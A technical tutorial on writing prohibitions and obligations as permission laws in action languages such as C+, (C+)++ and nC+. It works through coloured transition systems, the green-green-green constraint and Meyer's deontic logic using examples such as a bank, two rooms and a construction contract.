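# Writing permissions and obligations for autonomous agents in action languages, and checking them

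## States, actions and rules: what an action language describes

An action language is a formal notation for describing how actions change a system and what otherwise stays the same. A description is a list of short laws, for instance that toggling a switch turns the light on if it was off. Together the laws define a graph of every possible state of the system and every step between states. Researchers in artificial intelligence have developed such languages since the early 1990s, mostly for planning, prediction and diagnosis.

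The same notation can also express rules of conduct. Once a description specifies every step an agent (a person, program or robot) can take, further laws can classify those steps as acceptable or unacceptable. Software can then work out what follows, for example whether an agent that obeys the rules can still end up in a forbidden state. Marek Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, extended the action language C+ in this way at Imperial College London. Robert Craven, in *Policies, Norms and Actions*, later combined such rules with enforced access controls in one model. Michael Gelfond, one of the inventors of action languages, and Jorge Lobo instead created AOPL, a policy language that keeps the rules of conduct separate from the description of the system.

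### Transition systems

A fluent is a property whose value can change from state to state, such as whether a door is locked, where a train is, or who has the floor in a meeting. A state gives every fluent a value. An action constant names something that may happen during a step, and it has a value in each step. That value can be true or false, or something else, such as a direction. Sergot imagines three trains, each of which can move east, west, north or south or stay idle, and can whistle or keep silent. Each step gives every train one of these five movement values and every whistle a value of true or false, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. The label of a step is its combination of values for all the action constants. A single step can therefore contain several actions at once, or none. If it contains none, the state may still change, depending on the laws.

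A labelled transition system consists of a set S of states, a set A of labels and a set R ⊆ S × A × S of transitions. Each transition is a triple (s, e, s′) of a starting state s, a label e and a resulting state s′. The system can be drawn as a graph with states as nodes and transitions as labelled arrows. If no arrow with a given label leaves a state, the combination of actions that the label represents cannot happen there. If two arrows with the same label leave a state, the step has more than one possible outcome and is called nondeterministic. A run is a path through the graph, s₀ e₀ s₁ e₁ … sₘ, and its length m is the number of steps. Planning is then a search for a run that ends in a desired state.

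Ten true-or-false fluents already allow 1,024 states, so nobody draws these graphs by hand except for teaching. The laws are the compact form.

### The laws of C+

C+ has three basic forms of law. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ⊤ is a formula that always holds, and ⊥ is a formula that never holds.

A *static law*, `F if G`, relates fluents within a single state: where G holds, there is a reason for F to hold. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *Action Languages*, use the example of a suitcase with two latches:

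`open if up(latch1) ∧ up(latch2)`

Three fluents give eight combinations. The law excludes the one in which both latches are up and the suitcase is shut, leaving seven states. Static laws also give actions indirect effects, called ramifications. For example, if the second latch is already up, flipping the first one up opens the suitcase through the static law, so this effect doesn't have to be written down separately. Describing ramifications without listing them all was for years one of the hard problems in the field.

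An *action constraint*, `A if G`, concerns the label of a step. (Most papers on C+ call it an "action dynamic law".) For a shop where opening the door sets off a chime, the law `chime if open_door` makes the chime sound in every step in which someone opens the door. G may also mention fluents, so that a chime could sound only while the shop is closed. Action constants don't have to name acts. Sergot suggests a constant `unusual` that is true of any transition the author considers out of the ordinary, and permission laws mark transitions as acceptable or not in the same way.

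A *fluent dynamic law*, `F if G after H`, spans a step. F and G refer to the resulting state; H refers to the starting state and to the label. Authors mostly use it for the direct effects of actions, and C+ has the keyword `causes` for that:

`toggle causes on if ¬on`
`toggle causes ¬on if on`

Written in full, the first line is `on if ⊤ after toggle ∧ ¬on`. When G is ⊤, as it is here, Craven omits it and writes `F after H`. Sergot warns against taking the word "causes" literally. If Jack is tired whenever he leaves work, `leaves_work(Jack) causes tired(Jack)` is a correct law, even though leaving work isn't what made him tired.

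The other keywords abbreviate laws of these three forms.

| Keyword | In full | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| `inertial f` | `f=v if f=v after f=v`, for every value v | A locked door stays locked until someone unlocks it |
| `exogenous a` | `a=v if a=v`, for every value v | A customer may or may not ring; the description offers no explanation either way |
| `default F if G` | `F if F ∧ G` | A paper cup with a hole in it is empty, unless someone has just filled it |
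| `nonexecutable A if F` | `⊥ after A ∧ F` | Nobody can board a train that has already left |
| `A may cause F` | `F if F after A` | A tossed coin may land heads |

Several of the expansions have an effect in C+ even though they look empty. "F if F" is a tautology in classical logic, but in C+ a step can lead to a state only if the laws supply a reason for every fluent value in that state. A default for F supplies a reason for F wherever F holds, so only ¬F needs a reason from another law. Inertia supplies a reason for a value only when the fluent already had that value. Declaring an action exogenous supplies a reason both for its happening and for its not happening, which leaves open whether it happens. The exact definition uses causal theories, which are sets of rules of the form "F is caused if G holds".

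A description's author must therefore declare persistence separately for each fluent, and forgetting to do so can have odd results. Sergot works through a description with the fluents `rich`, `happy` and `on` (a light switch, unrelated to the rest). Winning makes a person rich, losing makes a person not rich, and a static law, `happy if rich`, makes rich people happy. With all three fluents inertial, there are six states, and a person who loses a fortune stays happy. Deleting the line `inertial happy` removes transitions rather than letting mood vary freely. No law then supplies a reason for being unhappy, or for being happy without being rich, so every transition into such a state disappears, including every transition in which someone loses. Adding `default ¬happy` brings losing back, and the loser now becomes unhappy at once. Declaring `happy` exogenous also brings losing back, but flipping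 the light switch can then leave a person who is not rich in either mood. This matters when writing rules of conduct because a missing line can delete the forbidden steps from the graph, in which case a check for violations will find none.

A condition called definiteness recurs throughout the literature. An action description is definite when the head of each law (the part before `if` or `after`) is either ⊥ or a single atom, and no atom is the head of infinitely many laws. An atom gives one constant one value, and for true-or-false constants ¬p also counts as an atom. A law whose head is "rich or happy" breaks the condition. So does a law whose head joins two atoms with "and", but one can split it into two laws with single-atom heads. Definite descriptions translate directly into ordinary propositional logic, for which fast solvers exist, and Craven uses only definite descriptions in the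 examples.

### A complete description with two states

The smallest of Craven's examples has two fluents, p and q, and one action, a:

`q if p`
`¬q if ¬p`
`p after a`
`¬p after ¬a`
`exogenous a`

This example can be read as a description of a doorbell. The action a means that a visitor holds the button down during a step, p means that the circuit is closed, and q means that the bell is ringing. The static laws relate the bell to the circuit. The dynamic laws relate the circuit to the button, and the last line leaves the visitor free to press it or not.

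Two fluents allow four combinations. The static laws exclude a closed circuit with a silent bell and an open circuit with a ringing one. That leaves a *ringing* state (p, q) and a *quiet* state (¬p, ¬q). In each of them the visitor can hold the button or leave it alone, so the system has four transitions:

| Starting state | Button | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | held | ringing |
| quiet | not held | quiet |
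| ringing | held | ringing |
| ringing | not held | quiet |

Holding the button gives a reason for p, and p gives a reason for q. The first row belongs in the table because these are exactly the fluent values of the ringing state. Holding the button cannot lead to the quiet state, because the laws supply p and the quiet state contains ¬p. Two starting states, two labels and two resulting states make eight candidate triples, and the same test rules out the four that are not in the table.

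The bell rings as an indirect effect, since no law mentions both the bell and the button. Nothing here is inertial, and the circuit opens as soon as the visitor lets go. If `inertial p` replaces `¬p after ¬a`, the fourth row changes. No law opens the circuit any more, so a ringing bell keeps ringing after the visitor has let go, and nobody can switch it off. *Action Language BC+* (Babb and Lee, 2025) uses this variant, without the bell, to introduce transition systems for BC+.

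### From A to C+ and AL_d

Gelfond and Lifschitz published the first action language, A, in 1993. Its laws all have the form "action causes effect if condition", its fluents are true or false, every action has at most one outcome in a given state, and every fluent persists unless an action changes it. The language B added static laws, which can express indirect effects. Giunchiglia and Lifschitz (1998), in *An Action Language Based on Causal Explanation*, introduced C, which distinguishes a fact being true from it having a cause. C made persistence optional and provided a convenient way to describe simultaneous actions and uncertain outcomes. C+ extended C with, among other things, fluents that take more than two values; the standard account is *Nonmonotonic causal theories* (Giunchiglia, Lee, Lifschitz, McCain and Turner, 2004). Gelfond's own line of languages, from AL (a close relative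 of B) to AL_d, kept persistence built in. AL_d appeared in 2009, and Inclezan and Gelfond (2015), in *Modular Action Language ALM*, describe it as their language of choice up to then. It has three kinds of statement (`causes`, `if` and `impossible`) and two kinds of fluent: inertial ones, and defined ones that are false unless a rule makes them true. Gelfond and Inclezan, in *Some Properties of System Descriptions of ALd*, identify a common core of the two lines that can be translated from AL_d to C+ by a simple rewriting. Babb and Lee point out that built-in persistence makes it awkward to describe the water level in a leaking container, while C and C+ are poorly suited to recursive definitions.

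### Norms that an agent can break

The laws described so far specify only what can happen. Rules of conduct need three more notions: a prohibition makes an action or state of affairs unacceptable, a permission makes it acceptable, and an obligation makes it unacceptable to leave something undone. At least in the simplest treatments, each can be defined in terms of the others. For example, forbidding smoking means not permitting it, and obliging drivers to stop at a red light means not permitting them to drive on.

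Craven understands a norm very broadly, as an expression of what is good and bad in some domain. Legal systems, auction protocols and Kantian ethics all count, and so do a diner's preferences over a menu, though Craven concedes that this last is a stretch. Norms classify what happens but do not prevent anything. Craven contrasts them with policies: "Norms regulate, policies regiment." A speed limit regulates, since a driver can exceed it, whereas a governor fitted to the engine regiments by making the vehicle unable to go faster.

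A transition system with two user accounts, `left` and `right`, and one file shows the difference between an enforced control and a norm. Each account either has or has not read the file, which gives four states. In any step either account, both or neither can read it, so there are sixteen transitions, and `right` reads the file in eight of them. Suppose the owner of the file wants `right` kept out. An enforced control deletes those eight transitions. The states in which `right` has read the file are still in the model, but no run that starts with the file unread reaches them. A norm with the same content keeps all sixteen transitions and marks those eight as unacceptable.

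The C+ keyword `nonexecutable` deletes transitions, so using it for whatever the rules forbid would erase the distinction between forbidden and impossible actions. Sergot first determines which actions the rules permit, and treats whether a system should disable the others as "a separate consideration", to settle afterwards.

There are good reasons to leave violations in the model. In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt consider open systems, whose members come from different makers and share no common goal. Such members may break the rules by accident, by necessity or by design, so what happens can differ from what ought to happen. In their model of a committee vote, the chair may close a ballot only after a set time. Closing it early still takes effect, but makes the chair liable to a sanction. If the description made early closing impossible, there would be no violation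 to sanction, and no way to work out what the committee should do after one. But a designer who controls the machine will often prefer to prevent violations, for example by locking a confidential file rather than just recording that `right` read it.

Craven's model can represent both norms and the controls meant to secure them, so it can be used to check whether the controls in force actually do so. The word "policy" is used in different ways. In Craven's slogan, a policy is something a system enforces. Other authors also use the word for a set of rules that software only compares with an agent's behaviour, and AOPL policies can be of this kind.

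### The programs that do the checking

A *satisfiability solver* takes a formula of propositional logic and returns an assignment of true and false that makes the formula true, or reports that none exists. To apply a solver to an action description, one fixes a length, say three steps, and translates the laws into a formula whose satisfying assignments are exactly the runs of that length. Sergot includes a version of the Yale shooting problem, a standard test case with a gun and a victim. To check whether loading the gun in the first step and firing it in the third always leaves the victim dead, one adds to the formula that the gun was loaded and fired at those times and that the victim is alive at the end. If the solver finds no assignment, the victim is dead at the end of every three-step run with those actions. The Causal Calculator, the original software for C+, works by this kind of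 translation.

A *model checker* takes a transition system and a property written in a temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". It reports whether the system has the property and, if not, can usually produce a run that shows why. The user doesn't have to fix the length of the runs beforehand. If the property is that the doorbell always falls silent eventually, a model checker would report that the system lacks it and return the run in which the visitor never lets go of the button.

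An *answer set solver* takes a logic program, a set of rules such as "conclude a if b holds and there is no proof of c". It returns the program's answer sets, which are the collections of conclusions that the rules support without circular reasoning. There may be one, several or none. AL_d gets its meaning from such programs, and Babb and Lee use the same solvers for C+ and for their own BC+. Gelfond and Inclezan give a description with two defined fluents and the laws `f if g` and `g if f`, so each fluent's only support is the other. In AL_d this description has a single state, with both fluents false. In C+, with both fluents false by default, the same two laws also allow a second state in which both are true, because each counts as a reason for the other. Anyone who moves rules between the two languages has to look for such loops first.

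## Writing prohibitions and obligations as laws

In the file example, the owner's norm marked as unacceptable every step in which the account `right` reads the file. (C+)++, the language that Sergot built on C+, needs one line for this:

`not-permitted read(right)`

nC+, a later version that Sergot developed with Craven, uses the same notation. Both languages keep the laws of C+ and add permission laws, which divide the states and transitions of the graph into green (acceptable) and red (unacceptable) ones.

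### The two forms of permission law

A *state permission law* has the form `not-permitted F`, where F is a formula about fluents. Every state in which F holds is red.

An *action permission law* has the form `not-permitted A if G`. A is a formula about action constants, and G may also contain fluents of the starting state. A transition is red if A and G both hold in it. Without the `if` part, the law applies in every state.

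In symbols, with ⊨ for "makes true" and s ∪ e for the fluent values of the starting state s together with the action values of the label e:

S_red = { s ∈ S : s ⊨ F for some law `not-permitted F` }

R_direct = { (s, e, s′) ∈ R : s ∪ e ⊨ A ∧ G for some law `not-permitted A if G` }

All states outside S_red are green. The red transitions are those in R_direct and those that the green-green-green constraint adds, which go from a green state to a red one. nC+ also has laws that mark a transition as red for one named agent only.

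If the owner of the file only wants `right` to wait until `left` has read it, the law is `not-permitted read(right) if ¬has_read(left)`. This law makes four transitions red instead of eight, because two of the four states satisfy its condition and `right` reads the file in two of the four transitions from each.

Sergot's definition of the colouring also uses a fuller form, `not-permitted A if F after G`, in which F describes the resulting state. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023), which Sergot and Craven co-wrote, illustrates what this adds with a builder under contract who can work safely or unsafely. Unsafe work may end with the job finished, the job unfinished, or an accident. The law `not-permitted unsafe_action` colours all three transitions red, whereas `not-permitted unsafe_action if accident after ⊤` colours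 only the one ending in an accident red. Under the second law, whether the builder has broken a rule depends on luck, and Kulicki and colleagues leave open whether such a norm is reasonable. Craven's account of nC+ has only the shorter form.

Obligations need no new machinery. `oblig F` abbreviates `not-permitted ¬F`, and `oblig A` abbreviates `not-permitted ¬A`. The rule about stopping at a red light becomes `oblig stop if light=red`, which reddens every step that starts at a red light and in which the driver doesn't stop. An obligation of this kind is due in the very next step; one that is due "by Friday" takes extra fluents. (AOPL has separate keywords for the two notions, `permitted` and `obl`.)

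Since A can be any formula about actions, one law can forbid a combination of actions. `not-permitted drink ∧ drive` marks red only one of the four combinations of drinking and driving, which is doing both. Splitting it into `not-permitted drink` and `not-permitted drive` marks three red, so only someone who does neither complies.

### Green by default

Permission laws never add or remove states or transitions. The other laws determine the graph, and the permission laws then colour it. Every green (permitted) transition is therefore possible. The same graph can be coloured with different rulebooks, which makes them easy to compare. Kulicki and colleagues go further and separate the norms from the action language entirely, so that they can colour any transition system, however it was produced.

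Whatever the laws don't mention is green. Sergot considered variants in which the laws specify what is permitted and the rest is red, but rejected them as "more awkward and rather unnatural", without saying much more. A practical reason to reject them is that whoever writes the laws would have to permit every harmless step explicitly, including steps in which nobody does anything.

The green default also has a mathematical advantage. Kulicki and colleagues define the *most permissive* colouring as the one that satisfies all the norms and reddens as little as possible, and norms of the kinds described here have exactly one. If two colourings satisfy the norms, so does a third that reddens only what both redden, and repeating this leads to a single smallest set of red states and transitions. The order of the laws makes no difference.

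Other systems take the same approach. In DALMAS, an architecture for multi-agent systems that Hjelmblom describes in *Norm-regulated Transition System Situations*, an agent may do anything that no norm explicitly prohibits. Under the access policies in Craven's report, by contrast, a request that no rule covers is refused.

Because steps are green by default, a forgotten prohibition leaves no trace in the graph. The steps it should have made red look the same as those that are correctly green. If steps were red by default, a forgotten permission would show up quickly, as a red arrow on a common action. Kulicki and colleagues mention a more symmetrical treatment of red and green as a possible extension, but expect it to have more theoretical than practical value.

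### Two rooms and three people

Sergot's main illustration is a dwelling with two connected rooms. Two men, a and b, and a woman, c, live in it, and a rule forbids a man and a woman to be alone together in a room. To keep the diagram small, exactly one person moves to the other room in each step, and nobody enters or leaves the dwelling. The fluent loc(x) gives the location of person x. The norm takes two state permission laws, one for each man, and in both of them p can be either room. The law for a is:

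`not-permitted loc(c)=p ∧ loc(a)=p ∧ ¬loc(b)=p`

The law for b is the same with a and b exchanged.

Three people and two rooms give eight states.

| Left room | Right room | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | nobody | green |
| a, b | c | green |
| a, c | b | red |
| b, c | a | red |
| a | b, c | red |
| b | a, c | red |
| c | a, b | green |
| nobody | a, b, c | green |

A state is red exactly when the two men are in different rooms, because the woman is then always alone with one of them. Her location does not affect the colour, although both laws mention her.

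Any of the three people can move in any state, so the graph has 24 transitions. Neither law mentions an action, so R_direct is empty, and any red transitions come from the green-green-green constraint.

These laws list the occupants by name, so they would have to be rewritten if a third man were added. Craven's variant has four rooms in a square, with one man m and one woman f. Static laws define a fluent `alone`, which is true of two agents who share a room with nobody else. The norm is then a single line, `not-permitted alone(m, f)`, which marks four of the sixteen states red. More agents would require more such laws, one for each pair of a man and a woman, but each could be just as short.

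### A norm on a state or on an action

Philosophers distinguish norms about what ought to be from norms about what ought to be done, and most rulebooks contain both. In examples from Kulicki and colleagues, "no food in laboratories" and "no more than four persons in a lift" concern states, while "no smoking" and "no copying" concern actions.

An author who uses an action law for a norm about states has to think of every way of reaching the bad state. Suppose the author of the two-room rules forbids a man to walk in on the woman when she is by herself:

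`not-permitted move(a)=p if loc(c)=p ∧ ¬loc(b)=p`

This law and a matching one for b turn four of the 24 transitions red. But a man can also end up alone with the woman when all three are in one room and the other man leaves. The four transitions where this happens stay green, as do all eight states, including the four that the rule was meant to exclude. A sign of this error in the graph is that both red and green arrows lead to a state that the law's author meant to prohibit.

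The opposite error is to use a state law to prohibit an action. Sergot imagines a bank that no longer permits withdrawals of less than 20 euro because of the paperwork. A customer who withdraws 10 euro from a balance of 20 ends up with a balance of 10, as does a customer who pays 10 euro into an empty account. Because a state in C+ doesn't record how the system reached it, a state law could prohibit the withdrawal only by marking the balance of 10 red, which would put the depositor in breach as well.

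Sometimes both forms are reasonable but mean different things. The owner of the file could write the state law `not-permitted has_read(right)` instead of the action law `not-permitted read(right)`. Nothing can undo the reading, so under the state law every state after a breach is red. Under the action law, only the reading is red and the states stay green. The state law suits an owner who worries about what `right` now knows, and the action law suits one who worries about the access.

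State norms and action norms also classify steps differently when the system is already in a forbidden state. Kulicki and colleagues compare a state norm that forbids having the heating on while a window is open with an action norm that forbids any action resulting in that state. If the window is already open and the heating on, the state norm makes the present state red but leaves a step in which nobody touches either one green, whereas the action norm makes that step red.

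### With or without a condition

The rule that fire doors must stay shut except in an emergency can be written as the conditional law `not-permitted open_fire_door if ¬emergency`. Without the condition, the transition in which someone opens the door to escape a fire would be coloured red. Exceptions can also be written as explicit permissions that override a general prohibition, and nC+ has some support for this. Kulicki and colleagues are also studying priorities between conflicting norms, but with such priorities there may be more than one most permissive colouring.

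A missing condition does more damage in an obligation. Kulicki and colleagues describe someone with an overdue debt of £20,000 and £10,000 in cash, who can either buy a car or pay off half the debt. A state norm against overdue debts gives no guidance here, since the debtor is in a red state before and after either choice. A conditional obligation does:

`oblig pay if overdue_debt ∧ has_cash`

This law marks buying the car red and leaves the part payment green. If the author omits the condition `has_cash`, the obligation still applies after the money is gone. Paying is then impossible, so every transition from that state is red. The opposing laws `oblig A` and `oblig ¬A` together make every transition from every state red. The language accepts both laws, so the only sign of the conflict is that all transitions leaving a state are red.

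Hjelmblom treats a norm as meaningless if it leaves some states without any permitted step, and works out which norms do this in a simpler setting. A transition can keep a condition d true, keep it false, make it true or make it false. A norm can prohibit any selection of these four types, which gives sixteen possible norms. Seven of them leave some states without a permitted step because they prohibit both types that start with d true, or both types that start with d false. Hjelmblom discards these seven because an action can affect only whether d holds afterwards. Nine norms remain, including the one that prohibits nothing.

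Conditions on state norms cause a different sort of trouble. A state permission law has no `if` part, so the condition has to go into the formula. In the building contract, the rule that the work must be done once the deadline has passed becomes:

`not-permitted deadline_passed ∧ ¬work_done`

In the logic that Kulicki and colleagues use, the formula "if the deadline has passed, then it is obligatory that the work is done" does not express this rule, because an obligation about states holds throughout the graph or not at all. If the deadline has passed in even one state, the formula makes every state in which the work is unfinished red. That includes the initial state, where the deadline is still ahead, so the builder would be in breach from the start.

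Sergot also allows laws to mention the colours, through a fluent `status` and an action constant `trans`, each with the values green and red. A duty to repair something can then have the condition `status=red`. Kulicki and colleagues keep the colours out of their norms, which helps guarantee a unique most permissive colouring.

### Forbidden or impossible

The bank's customers can still make small withdrawals after the ban, so the right keyword is `not-permitted`, not `nonexecutable`. Similarly, for states the choice is between a permission law and a static law of the form `⊥ if F`, which removes every state in which F holds.

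In the two-room example, mistakenly writing the two permission laws as static laws removes the four red states and every transition into or out of them. Moving either man from one of the remaining states would lead to a removed state, so only the woman can move. Four of the 24 transitions remain, and the graph splits into two separate halves, one where both men always stay in the left room and one where both always stay in the right.

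The reverse mistake is to write a physical fact as a prohibition. Sergot's description has a law that makes it impossible to move to a room one is already in. If a `not-permitted` law replaces it, each state gains three red loops, one for each person moving to the room they are already in. The graph then has 48 transitions instead of 24, and a search for violations can return ones that nobody could commit.

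## Linking forbidden outcomes to forbidden actions

The laws of the two-room example forbid certain states and don't mention moving. The occupants can comply only by choosing their moves, however, so they need to know which moves the laws rule out. (C+)++ derives this from the *green-green-green constraint*: a green transition that starts in a green state must end in a green state. Sergot builds it into every coloured transition system:

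if (s, e, s′) ∈ R_green and s ∈ S_green, then s′ ∈ S_green

It follows that every transition from a green state to a red one is red, and the definition of the colouring uses the constraint in this form. R_direct again stands for the transitions that the action permission laws make red:

R_red = R_direct ∪ { (s, e, s′) ∈ R : s ∈ S_green and s′ ∈ S_red }

Craven explains the intuition: if things are going well and nothing bad happens, then things are still going well. (One sentence in Craven's report has a slip. It requires every *red* transition from a green state to end in a red state, which would make it impossible to forbid an action with a harmless result. The formal definition further on in the same report agrees with Sergot's.)

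The constraint excludes only one of the eight possible colour combinations of starting state, transition and resulting state. A red transition can still end in a green state, as the bank's unwanted small withdrawals do, and a green transition can end in a red state if it started in one.

The constraint guarantees that a run never reaches a red state if it starts in a green state and contains only green transitions. An agent that wants to avoid forbidden states therefore only has to check the colour of its next transition. But the constraint covers only one transition at a time. If all the transitions leaving a green state lead to red states, they must all be red, while a transition into that green state can still be green. An agent can therefore comply at every step and still reach a state with no permitted transition.

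### The two rooms recounted

In the two-room example, where a state is red when the two men are apart, the woman's moves never change the colour of the state, and a man's move always does. With four green states, four red states and three possible movers in each, the 24 transitions divide as follows:

| Who moves | From a green state | From a red state |
|---|---|---|
| the woman | 4 transitions, to green states | 4 transitions, to red states |
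| one of the men | 8 transitions, to red states | 8 transitions, to green states |

The constraint marks as red the eight transitions that go from a green state to a red state, and leaves the other sixteen green. In four of the eight, one man walks out and leaves the other alone with the woman. The action law against walking in on her does not cover these four.

The four transitions between red states, in which the woman leaves one man and joins the other, stay green. Craven concludes from such transitions that removing every red transition from a system doesn't guarantee that the system will ever leave a red state.

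The constraint also works through indirect effects. Sergot imagines a republic where a child becomes a citizen at birth if either parent is a citizen, and where, for some reason, the children of Adam and Eve may not be citizens:

`not-permitted citizen(X) ∧ parent(X, Adam) ∧ parent(X, Eve)`

The law doesn't mention births, but Sergot infers from it that Adam and Eve may not have a child while either of them is a citizen. Strictly, the constraint forbids only the first such birth. Once that child is a citizen, the state is red, so the birth of a second child leads from one red state to another, and that transition stays green. With only two colours, a state with two breaches of the same kind is marked the same as a state with one. Kulicki and colleagues mention a refinement by Sergot and Craven that could distinguish the two, because it ranks states by how well they comply with the norms.

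### The bank and the order of the defaults

Sergot's bank has one customer, whose balance is a multiple of 10 euro and may be negative. The customer can deposit 10 euro, withdraw 10 euro or withdraw 20 euro. Negative balances are forbidden, and so is any withdrawal when the balance is zero or less. The laws could be written like this:

`not-permitted balance<0`
`not-permitted withdraw(10) ∨ withdraw(20) if balance≤0`

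Neither law forbids withdrawing 20 euro from a balance of 10, although this overdraws the account. The constraint is supposed to forbid the withdrawal, but whether it does depends on when one applies it.

Suppose we first colour green every transition that the laws don't forbid. The withdrawal from 10 to −10 is then green. Because it ends in a red state, the constraint requires its starting state, a balance of 10, to be red. The deposit from 0 to 10 is also green, so 0 must be red too. The green withdrawal from 20 to 10 makes 20 red, and the same reasoning applies to every higher balance. The default that makes states green then has no states left to apply to, because every balance is red, however large.

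The right order starts with the states. All balances of zero or more are green by default. The constraint then reddens any transition from one of them to a negative balance, and the remaining transitions are green by default:

| Balance before | Deposit 10 | Withdraw 10 | Withdraw 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | green | green | green |
| 10 | green | green | red, by the constraint |
| 0 | green | red, by the second law | red, by the second law |
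| −10 | green | red, by the second law | red, by the second law |
| −20 | green | red, by the second law | red, by the second law |

The constraint changes a single entry, the withdrawal that overdraws the account.

Order matters because the constraint forbids only the combination of a green start, a green transition and a red end, so colouring either the transition or the start red satisfies it. Both final colourings obey the bank's two laws and the constraint, and neither is more permissive, because one has fewer red states and the other has one fewer red transition. The earlier argument for a unique most permissive colouring also fails here. If only what is red in both colourings is made red, the withdrawal from 10 to −10 becomes a green transition from a green state to a red one, which breaks the constraint. Sergot's definition removes the ambiguity by always colouring the transition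 red, and the translation into causal theories has a rule that does the same.

### Meyer's rule

John-Jules Meyer had proposed a simpler link between outcomes and actions in 1988, using dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about what holds after an action or a program has run. In this logic [α]G means that G holds after every possible performance of the action α. Meyer borrowed a constant V from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, which is true in states where some rule has been violated. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, a retrospective from 2019, restates the three definitions:

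- Fα = [α]V (α is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation)
- Pα = ¬Fα (α is permitted if it is not forbidden)
- Oα = F(not α) (α is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden)

The rule takes no account of the state in which the action starts. Kulicki and colleagues object that it forbids almost everything to someone already in breach. If a person has an overdue debt, then paying taxes, giving flowers to a neighbour and repaying part of the debt all lead to a state in which a debt is still overdue. Meyer's rule therefore forbids all three, which Kulicki and colleagues call "simply not tenable". Sergot makes the same point with the bank. A customer who deposits 10 euro at a balance of −20 is still overdrawn, so the rule forbids the deposit. If there are two customers and one is overdrawn, the rule even forbids the other to deposit or withdraw.

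Meyer accepts that this is a problem and describes two remedies, both from work with colleagues in the 1990s. One is to have a separate violation constant for each norm. It is then at least clear that the flowers are "forbidden" only because an earlier breach persists. The other is to compare the situations before and after the action:

| Before the action | After the action | Classification |
|---|---|---|
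| no violation | violation | deterioration (undesirable) |
| no violation | no violation | indifferent |
| violation | violation | indifferent |
| violation | no violation | improvement (desirable) |

The green-green-green constraint forbids only what is in the top row. Meyer's 1989 rule for bank databases had a similar restriction, since a negative balance produced a new violation only if there was none already. In the third row, the part payment and the flowers are still in the same class. Saying that the debtor ought to pay rather than buy flowers requires another norm, such as the conditional obligation to pay when there is cash.

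Meyer's rule differs from coloured transition systems in two other ways. First, the formula [α]V forbids an action only when all its outcomes are violations, so an action that might turn out well is permitted even if it might also turn out badly. In a coloured transition system, each outcome is a separate transition with its own colour. Second, Meyer's rule judges a sequence of actions only by the state at its end. Ron van der Meyden pointed out that, as a result, if opening a door is permitted after the president has been killed, then killing the president and then opening the door is also permitted.

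van der Meyden (1990), in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, separates two notions of permission. One is the mere absence of a prohibition, and the other, "free choice permission", leaves the agent free to choose among the ways of performing the action. By Meyer's account, the models of this logic mark single transitions as green, and a sequence is green only if all its steps are. The killing then counts against the sequence whatever follows it. The same holds in (C+)++, where a red step stays red even if the run later returns to a green state.

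### The constraint as an option

In (C+)++ and nC+, a colouring that breaks the green-green-green constraint is not well defined. Kulicki and colleagues turn the constraint into an optional definition within a modal language, a logic with operators for "in every state" and "in every transition from here". The language has two sorts of formula. State formulas, written G below, describe states, and transition formulas, written φ, describe transitions. Four operators connect them:

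- 0:G is true of a transition whose starting state satisfies G.
- 1:G is true of a transition whose resulting state satisfies G.
- □G is true if G holds in every state of the system.
- □ₜφ is true in a state if φ holds of every transition that leaves it. (The original symbol has an arrow where the t stands.)

For example, □ₜ(φ → 1:G) says that every transition of type φ from the current state results in G. Two special atoms, redₛ for states and redₜ for transitions, represent the colours, and greenₛ and greenₜ are their negations. Prohibition and obligation are then abbreviations:

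| Formula | Reading | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| FₛG | states in which G holds are forbidden | □(G → redₛ) |
| OₛG | it is obligatory that G holds | □(greenₛ → G) |
| Fₜφ | transitions of type φ are forbidden here | □ₜ(φ → redₜ) |
| Oₜφ | a transition of type φ is obligatory here | □ₜ(greenₜ → φ) |

Obligations and prohibitions on transitions, unlike those on states, can differ from one state to the next. A type of transition is permitted in a state if at least one transition of that type from that state is green.

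The constraint enters through a new atom, redₜ†, which is true of the transitions that are red already and of those that lead from a green state to a red one:

redₜ† = redₜ ∨ (0:greenₛ ∧ 1:redₛ)

Its negation is greenₜ†, and putting these atoms in place of redₜ and greenₜ gives the operators Fₜ† and Oₜ†. Every transition that is redₜ is also redₜ†, so every obligation that holds without the constraint also holds with it. The constraint adds new ones, according to this general law:

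OₛG ∧ greenₛ → Oₜ† 1:G

A norm about states implies a norm about actions. If G ought to hold and the present state is green, then the next step ought to end in a state where G holds.

Kulicki and colleagues call the constraint a fundamental principle that is "not readily challenged" and expect readers to be mostly interested in the † versions. Having both atoms lets one distinguish transitions that a norm forbids directly from those that are red only because of where they lead.

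They also state that their most permissive colouring keeps the set of redₜ† transitions as small as possible. The bank example contradicts this unless the colours of the states are fixed beforehand. If every balance were red, no transition would start in a green state, so the withdrawal from 10 to −10 would be greenₜ†.

### The construction contract

The builder's contract from the discussion of safe and unsafe work has four states. In s₁ the deadline has not passed and the work is unfinished. The deadline has passed in the other three states. The work is unfinished in s₂ and finished in s₃, while in s₄ there has been an accident and the work is unfinished. To keep the example small, any work done in s₁ takes the builder past the deadline. Safe work leads to s₂ or s₃, and unsafe work leads to s₂, s₃ or s₄, so there are five transitions from s₁.

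The contract contains three norms:

- □Fₜ unsafe_action
- Fₛ(deadline_passed ∧ ¬work_done)
- Fₛ accident

The two state norms make s₂ and s₄ red, and s₁ and s₃ remain green. The action norm reddens the three unsafe transitions.

| Work in s₁ | Result | Colour from the norms alone | Colour with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | s₃, finished | green | green |
| safe | s₂, unfinished | green | red |
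| unsafe | s₃, finished | red | red |
| unsafe | s₂, unfinished | red | red |
| unsafe | s₄, accident | red | red |

Without the constraint, the builder's only obligation for the next step is to work safely. Adding the constraint leaves only one acceptable transition, in which the builder works safely and finishes on time.

Yet the builder can choose only between safe and unsafe work. Both rows for safe work start in the same state with the same action, and neither the state nor the action determines whether the work gets finished. So a careful builder who misses the deadline has taken part in a red transition through bad luck. Whether a transition was red also depended on luck under the law that forbade unsafe work only when it ended in an accident. This is easier to accept if red means that the whole step was unacceptable and does not imply that the builder was at fault.

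### Complete obligations

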